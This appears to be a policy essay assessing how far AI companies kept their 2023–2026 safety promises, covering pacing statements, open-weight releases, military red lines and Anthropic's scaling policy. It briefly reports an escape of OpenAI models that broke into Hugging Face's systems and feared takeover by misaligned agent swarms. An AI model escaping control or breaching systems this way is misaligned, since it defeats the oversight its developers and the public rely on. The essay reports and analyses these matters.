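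Anthropic acknowledged that a real pause would take a lot of work. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and someone would have to define what starts the pause, what ends it and who judges whether those conditions are met. Anthropic wrote that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that past arms-control regimes took decades to build. It promised research and a series of meetings on the problem.

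On 28 July, employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement warning that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. More than 1,200 people soon signed, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

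The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's roundup of reactions, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduced a rough count showing that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed the open letter by the first evening, compared with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI said that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. It had used the same phrase in 2023, but by the time of the letter its own models were doing part of the research.

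The letter did not yet ask any company to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" and wanted only the ability to have one later. Mowshowitz thought this was the letter's strength, since people who disagreed about the danger could all sign it. Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks AI is likely to destroy civilisation, called the letter's "may need" a weasel phrase of the kind usually needed to get signatures. They may both be right, because the vagueness that attracted so many signatures also means that nobody can later accuse a signatory of breaking the letter's terms.

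One signatory, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, went further and wrote that he would like the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, even before the government got involved. Another signatory, Stephanie Chan, counted Demis Hassabis among the AI leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down. Supporting that ability is a weaker commitment than saying when he would use it, and a year earlier he had said that AI systems at the time did not warrant a pause. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an industry-wide standards body to test frontier models, and other AI leaders endorsed it.

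Altman told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from the same summer, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. If he is right that governments move slowly, a company that makes its own restraint depend on them should expect to wait a long time.

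### The endorsements of 12 September

The tone changed in early September. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what its developers intend, well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said of his employer and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. He thought the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

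That Saturday, Amodei published his own position in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. His second was the July escape of OpenAI's models, which had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

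Amodei also explained why he had not asked for this before. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous AI, just as experiments on bacteria would teach little about human psychology. Current models, he argued, are a "gold mine of insight", so an extra year or two would now be worth having. This argument is sensible, and it resembles the case that OpenAI's researchers once made for practising on weak web agents. It also adds a condition, that models be strong enough to be worth studying, which Amodei says has been met.

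His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

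Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, regardless of what others did. Evaluators could tell the public whether a company that claimed to be slowing down was doing so, but they don't slow anything down by themselves. The steps that would limit speed all depended on other people. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Dario Amodei's competitors agreed with his essay within hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had been conspicuously missing from the July letter, wrote "Dario is right" at about 11 a.m., an hour after the essay appeared. Altman wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that the details needed working through.

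None of these three posts contains a date, a number or an action, so the promises in them can't be broken. Altman went further elsewhere. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that he called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reported that he accepted that the shift towards safety would have a drawback. He also said that OpenAI would not go public that year, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

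Karpf agreed that the race was dangerous but objected to letting the people who were winning it set its speed. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time and advertising a market worth $30 trillion. A slowdown designed by the leaders may well protect their lead. That is a reason to have outsiders check and enforce it, but it doesn't show that Amodei was wrong about the danger.

### What the companies had done by December

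Two months later, frontier models were improving faster than before. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Google also released two new models (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the record of 169 that GPT-6 Astra had set about two months earlier. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the releases alone give no sign that the industry had agreed to slow down.

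The companies can answer that development of these models was well advanced by 12 September, and that pacing was always going to affect the next generation first. Amodei (2026) offered some evidence for this on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

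Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). And it adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

Amodei wanted the law to require a much longer wait. His essay proposed five principles for legislation, which *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

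| Statement, 2026 | What it asked of others | What Anthropic undertook alone |
|---|---|---|
| *When AI builds itself*, June | A verifiable way for all leading developers to slow or pause | Research and meetings |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September | Common limits among democracies, then agreements with China | Embedded evaluators |
| *Part 2*, November | Laws, including a wait of 60 to 90 days | A six-week delay, a 14-day wait, staff moved to safety |

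In this part of the record, the delay comes closest to a company acting against its own interest because it had said it would be careful. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders can't easily check whether the delay happened, because a training run that starts in January looks the same whether or not the company meant to start in November. Evaluators with access to Anthropic's internal plans could find out.

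Reactions were divided. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one commenter replied that this was more than a delay because moving so many researchers was also a sacrifice. Häggström (2026) harshly criticized the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. After the first essay, he had compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. He now thought the proposed speed was closer to 85, and he wanted the car to stop.

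Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of self-improvement and the danger point, in which case the waiting periods would add 84 days in total. They might add less, because older models can continue the research during each wait. Amodei presented the rule as an experiment and "a first small step", which is a fair description.

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August, but the pause followed the Hugging Face breach and came before the September endorsements. By mid-November OpenAI had brought in what Mowshowitz called "somewhat embedded evaluators", so it has at least partly kept Altman's promise to follow Anthropic.

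On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed shared safety standards and mentioned placing "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", but also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so this is another conditional warning whose condition is some way off. Google DeepMind's main contributions were Hassabis's proposal for a standards body and his endorsement of Amodei's essay, neither of which will slow development unless other companies act.

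### Slowing down alone

All of these companies give much the same reason for not stopping. Anthropic wrote in June that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. If the careful companies slow down, the least careful one sets the pace and gets the money, the researchers and the influence over regulation. Each company therefore does better to keep going unless the others stop too.

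The same argument applies between countries. Amodei wrote that American companies could safely slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects that did not slow down would pull ahead. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause." Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also violate antitrust rules, and chatbot subscribers sued over the September endorsements within a week.

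David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was skeptical, and on the night of 12 September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily before any law required it. If they did not, he wrote, their calls would turn out to be "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, or an election-season "psyop". Sacks had argued that same day that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up, so he was daring the companies to do something he thought unwise. His test is still a good one, because a company that believes its own warnings should be willing to make some sacrifice to act on them before a law compels it.

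Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. The companies' argument about antitrust law and China is strong against a long pause by a single laboratory, but much weaker against smaller steps. Outside evaluators take up some staff time, and a company several months ahead of its Chinese rivals can lose six weeks and still be ahead. Delays of that size need no agreement with anyone, so neither antitrust law nor China explains why the companies did not start taking these steps earlier.

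By Sacks's test, Anthropic has given something up. How much is hard to say, since its share price rose by about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, and investors don't usually welcome a serious loss. The clearest measure may be the gap between the 14 days that Anthropic adopted for itself and the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants for everybody. If safety requires the longer wait, competition is presumably keeping Anthropic to the shorter one, and Anthropic should lengthen its wait if its rivals adopt one too.

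## Conditions placed on open release and military use

Companies have also limited who may have their models and how customers may use them. These limits are easier to check than a promise to slow down, because publishing a model or signing a contract is a definite act with a date.

Some of these limits are conditional warnings, and others are red lines, which a company says it will not cross. The plainest red lines are flat, meaning the company rules something out regardless of what AI can do or what happens in the world. A flat red line applies from the day the company states it, so no one has to argue about whether the time for caution has come. It is tested when a customer offers to pay for what the company has ruled out.

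### Open models

A company opens a model by publishing its weights. Anyone can then run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the company can't take the weights back.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. It acted on this prediction within a year. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write several passable paragraphs, but released only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the largest to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released bigger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

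During those nine months, outside researchers studied the risks. In a Cornell survey, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so withholding only the full model gave people little protection. Two master's students at Brown University had already published their own copy of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This report rates OpenAI's caution as "carried out", and OpenAI gave safety as its reason. But it had no product to sell at the time, so the delay did it little harm beyond some ridicule.

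OpenAI soon had a commercial reason for secrecy as well as a safety one. It sold access to GPT-3 from 2020 but did not release the weights, explaining that it needed the revenue and wanted to be able to cut off people who misused the model. In 2023 it withheld even the size of GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. When both reasons favour secrecy, people outside the company cannot tell how much safety matters to the decision.

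OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025. That January, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, Altman had said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about openness. In July he postponed the launch for more safety tests. In the most useful test, OpenAI's researchers retrained the larger of the two new models to be as harmful as they could make it in biology and hacking, and it still fell short of the company's threshold for high capability. This was a better precaution than those of 2019, because OpenAI tried out the misuse it feared before giving up control of the model. OpenAI seems to have wanted to publish a model largely because of competition.

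#### Hassabis and the one-year lag

In a 2024 interview, Demis Hassabis said that openness was almost always good and that open models were fine for now. He thought they would become dangerous in two to four years, or once systems were better able to carry out tasks on their own. He suggested that laboratories might openly release only models about a year behind the frontier, and he expected DeepMind to do so.

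His condition is met, since two years have passed and agents that work on their own for hours are ordinary products. Google has also done roughly what he suggested, keeping its main Gemini models closed and publishing the weights of a smaller family called Gemma. By Google's account, the largest Gemma 3 model, from March 2025, performed about as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which it had announced thirteen months earlier.

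That counts as "carried out", but Google was already following this policy when Hassabis described it, and the policy suits a company that sells access to Gemini. A fixed lag is also a strange answer to his worry. A model one year behind today's frontier is much more agentic than anything he could have seen in 2024, so the rule delays the release of the systems he was warning about but still allows it. In February 2025 he told Axios that Google was a "huge proponent of open science and open source". In the same interview he asked how anyone could stop bad actors from repurposing the technology, but he did not offer an answer.

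#### Zuckerberg's qualitative change

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was the best-known defender of open models in April 2024, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had not committed to releasing everything. He said Meta would not release a model openly if there was some qualitative change in what it could do and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible.

Meta decides whether each part of this condition is met, and Zuckerberg did not say what would count as a qualitative change. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and of two Llama 4 models in April 2025. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it released openly. In April 2026, Meta released its next flagship model, Muse Spark, but did not publish its weights.

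Meta's condition is too vague to judge whether it was met. Meta said it hoped to open later versions, which suggests it had not decided that openness was now irresponsible. It also had a business reason to stop giving its best work away, since Llama 4 had disappointed developers and Meta had since spent billions of dollars on a new research team.

These cases are weak evidence of how a company behaves when caution loses it money, since a company that keeps its weights private can charge for access. Military contracts are a harder test because caution there means turning down a customer.

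### Google's weapons pledge

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis obtained a pledge that Google would never use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), a TIME interview, describes this pledge as part of the contract. The pledge was unconditional and very broad, since armies also use software for payroll and weather forecasts.

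Google adopted narrower restrictions for the whole company four years later. It had been working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage and help select targets. Fortune (2026) recounts that several employees resigned in protest and Google decided not to renew the contract. In June 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI Principles. They ruled out weapons, as well as technologies that gather or use information "for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms", as quoted in The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025). Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

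By 2024 Google was selling its services, including DeepMind's AI, to the American and Israeli militaries, according to TIME. These sales may have been compatible with the 2018 principles, depending on what the militaries did with the services, but they are very hard to reconcile with the 2014 pledge. Google had made that pledge to DeepMind's founders, however, and people can usually release others from promises made to them. Hassabis seems to have done so. The 2018 principles were a promise to Google's staff and the public, and nobody asked them to release Google from it.

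On 4 February 2025, Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. The new text promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" and refers to international law and human rights. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, called this a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Senator Markey's office also complained of vague language in a letter.

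The 2018 pledge is best described as withdrawn before it was tested, since Google is not known to have built a weapon while the pledge was in force. The withdrawal was easy to see because Google had to delete a sentence, whereas Zuckerberg could become more or less cautious without contradicting anything he had said. Reporters noticed the deletion within hours. Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika wrote a blog post to accompany Google's new principles, but Fortune (2025) noted that it did not mention the vows. The post said that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with shared values should work together.

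#### Hassabis's explanation

Two months later Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on military use to get the resources to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," he replied. He gave two reasons for the change. The first was that the world had become much more dangerous, and he no longer took it for granted that democratic values would win. The second was that anyone could now use capable open models such as DeepSeek and Llama for any purpose.

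Google's pledge made no exception for a more dangerous world. The argument about geopolitics is serious, and many people who disliked military work in 2018 have changed their minds since Russia invaded Ukraine. But if Google had meant "no weapons unless democracies are under threat", it could have written that, and employees could have decided whether it was enough for them.

The argument about open models is weaker because it covers only ordinary chatbots, which an army could download if a developer refused to supply one. Customers can get the strongest closed models only from their developers. Hassabis partly conceded this by distinguishing "commoditized technology" from custom work. He said that Google would do custom work where it was the best in the world, such as in cyber defence and biosecurity, and called this a moral duty. In 2024 he had expected open models to become a danger, but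 by 2025 their spread was one of his reasons for relaxing a different safeguard.

He also said, "Nothing's changed about our principles," meaning that Google still required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Google did keep that general test, but the weapons pledge had existed so that nobody there would have to apply it to weapons. Without the pledge, whether Google would take on a weapons project depended on the judgment of whoever applied the test.

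### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic never promised to stay out of military work. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. But the terms for the department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

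The fullest account of the dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued in August. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but would not give up the two prohibitions. By January 2026 its terms permitted the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

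On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, and stop the rest of the government from using it too. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei later said these threats were contradictory because they treated Claude as both dangerous and essential.

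Amodei publicly refused two days later. Anthropic said the latest contract language had "made virtually no progress" on either use, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO says AI company ‘cannot in good conscience accede’* (2026). NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for these purposes. If that is true, the immediate stakes were small for both sides, and the dispute was mostly over who sets the limits.

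#### One flat line and one conditional one

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave quite different arguments for Anthropic's two red lines. He rejected mass domestic surveillance as "incompatible with democratic values". The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. This objection grows stronger as AI improves, so the red line on surveillance is unconditional.

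The restriction on autonomous weapons is conditional. Amodei wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's AI is not reliable enough to power them and the necessary guardrails don't exist. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but it had not accepted. Unlike most conditional warnings, which call for caution once AI becomes capable enough, this one applies only until AI is capable enough, so progress in AI will tend to loosen it.

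Even the absolute limit may have allowed exceptions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had offered in December 2025 to consider exceptions if the department called them in real time. Michael took this as a demand for a role in approving operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond the usage policies themselves. Still, a general could reasonably dislike having to call a software supplier during an operation.

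### What the refusal cost

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

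More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court it could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026, if the measures stood in full. Anthropic made this forecast while suing for relief, and Lin's preliminary injunction in March limited the immediate damage. By September, Anthropic said the designation had already cost it billions in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

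Anthropic's exact loss is uncertain, but Amodei refused even though Hegseth had spelled out most of the punishment three days in advance. This is stronger evidence of follow-through than the six-week training delay Anthropic announced in November, because outsiders can see both the refusal and at least some of the consequences. Anthropic also had its own reasons to refuse, since a weapon that killed the wrong people on Claude's advice would have been a disaster for the company. But that risk alone seems unlikely to have outweighed a government-wide ban.

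#### Two courts, two explanations

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which disagreed. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic. She noted that on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

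On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. The majority concluded in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not because of its views on regulation. It also thought the Pentagon had good reason to worry that Claude might not perform when needed, because restrictions Anthropic builds into the model had stopped it from doing tasks for government users.

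Lin had examined the same worry and found little basis for it. In the incident that the government kept citing, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The military's usage policy was purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it and could not see what the military did with the model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, making the broader argument that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". This is the government's best argument, because an army has to plan years ahead and a supplier that has ruled out two uses may rule out a third. But it supports buying from another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon do.

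The rulings have different implications for other companies. If Lin is right, the government punished Anthropic mainly for arguing in public, and a quieter company might have kept the same limits and suffered much less for it. If the appeals court is right, the refusal alone was enough. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Unless the full court overturns the decision, a company that sets similar limits now has to expect exclusion from military work.

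### Why one line held and another moved

Google soon agreed to much the same demand that Anthropic had refused. On 27 April 2026 it signed an amendment to its Pentagon contract that covers classified work, as Google confirmed in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". On the same day more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter opposing the deal. The leadership did not give way, although a staff revolt in 2018 had ended Google's part in Project Maven.

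Google's contract mentions both of Anthropic's prohibited uses. It bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance "without human oversight", IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported, but it also says that Google cannot "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Legal experts told reporters that the safety clauses were not binding. Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, whereas OpenAI kept control of its own, according to The Decoder. Google has therefore given up the means to enforce the contract's limits on weapons and surveillance.

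Anthropic's limits held partly because they were in terms that the Pentagon's suppliers had accepted, so the Pentagon could not remove them without Anthropic's consent. Google, by contrast, had put its pledge on a web page that it could edit alone. But DeepMind's original condition was also in a contract, and it lapsed once the people it protected stopped insisting on it. Anthropic does sometimes change its commitments, and it rewrote its promise to pause development in the same month as the dispute.

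Google's 2018 pledge lasted almost seven years, while Anthropic's refusal is nine months old. Google has also turned down weapons work since deleting the pledge. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Google can therefore still refuse weapons work without a written pledge, but its staff and the public no longer have a promise to cite when it accepts such work.

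Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons will probably be harder to maintain than its restriction on surveillance, and Anthropic's own progress may be the reason. As models improve, the Pentagon will be able to argue that they are reliable enough, and at some point it may be right. In his statement, Amodei does not specify what error rate Anthropic would accept or who would measure it.

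## Anthropic's promise to pause, from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to settle questions of that kind in advance: which abilities would make a model dangerous, how to test for them, and what the company would do if its safeguards were not ready. In the first version, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause in that case. It withdrew the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. The timing was probably a coincidence, since Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it for a year.

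### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. An ASL-1 system, such as a chess program, obviously could not cause a catastrophe, by which Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic put its own models of the time at ASL-2 because they showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but were too unreliable to help a terrorist much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without help.

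Anthropic had to secure an ASL-3 model's weights before training it further. Criminals and terrorists had to be unlikely to steal the weights, and even a state should be able to steal them only at significant expense. Before anyone inside or outside the company used the model, leading experts had to spend dozens of hours trying, without success, to get it to help cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models improved faster than it could prepare such safeguards. It would test a model each time the model's effective compute (roughly, the computing power used to train it, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to set the tests to trigger while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute below the danger point. If a model narrowly missed triggering them, Anthropic would therefore test it again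 before it reached that point.

Anthropic promised to stop training and investigate if a test indicated a dangerous capability and the required safeguards were missing. If the test proved too sensitive, the company would write a better one and update the policy before resuming training. If the danger was real, it would not resume until it had defined the next safety level and put the security measures in place. It would restrict access to a model that had already exceeded its safety level and consider deleting it. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

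Anthropic publicized this promise. When it announced the policy, the company explained that the levels "implicitly" required it to pause training if safety fell behind. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's paper responding to the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said that the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

Few conditional warnings by AI companies have been this testable. Anthropic was writing about its own conduct, used the verb "commit", and described both the condition and the precaution it would then take. The weakness was that Anthropic would also run the tests and judge the results.

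### Revisions in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic found the first version awkward to follow. After a year, it admitted on its policy page that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It concluded that it needed more flexibility. Version 2.0, of October 2024, lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold buffer because nobody could measure it with confidence.

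Version 2.0 loosened some parts of the policy, but it required Anthropic to make the case that a model was well below each capability threshold, and to act as though the model had crossed the threshold if it could not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) also kept the main promise, still describing itself as "a public commitment" not to train or release models that could do catastrophic damage unless adequate safeguards were in place.

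But version 2.0 also widened an exception, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic had said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a rogue state was scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate the danger. Anthropic left this large change out of its changelog's list of notable changes, which fits Zhu's finding that companies often fail to explain material revisions.

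Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, removed a smaller promise. In 2023 Anthropic had committed to writing its ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3, so that it would know what the next level required. It now said the rule added unnecessary complexity, because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. Less than two months later it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, by which point the old promise would have required the ASL-4 measures to be written. It had described some of the abilities that would call for ASL-4 but not the safeguards themselves, which it never finished writing.

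Version 2.2, of 14 May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of ordinary users getting past the model's safeguards, and that few employees were in a position to steal the model. That is plausible, but it is uncomfortable that Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month it had to meet it.

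### The ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic activated the safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not shown that the model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological or chemical weapon, but it could no longer rule this out, which was enough to trigger the safeguards under its own rule.

The most visible safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate programs that read users' questions and the model's answers and block help with such weapons. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief would need longer to copy the weights. Karnofsky thinks the company would not have made its models so hard to trick without something like the RSP. Anthropic had to build the classifiers into every product, pay to run them and deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked. This work involved many departments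 with other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared reason to do it. Karnofsky is an insider and married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, but his account is detailed and includes failures. For example, he thought the security effort had mixed results because staff disagreed about what the standard required.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers had not covered its contractors' conversations with Claude from May 2025 to April 2026, about 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The policy allowed different controls for internal and trusted users. But ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had not noticed the gap, so it can hardly have left the contractors out deliberately. Anthropic did partly act on its caution, since the safeguards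 applied to ordinary users from the start. Nobody has reported that a contractor exploited the gap.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved many of the stricter safeguards into the second group and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One of these safeguards was security strong enough to keep hackers working for a government from stealing a model's weights.

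| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Whenever safeguards fall behind | The same, but temporary substitutes come first | Required only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Careless rivals | Grounds for loosening only in an extreme emergency | Grounds for loosening if they pass a threshold | The main reason for making fewer promises |
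| Future safeguards | Write ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 | Rule dropped in March 2025 | Strong arguments for safety replace fixed levels |
| Public evidence | Test results where possible | Summaries of reports on abilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever others did. It also kept a Responsible Scaling Officer, a channel for anonymous complaints and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its own procedures.

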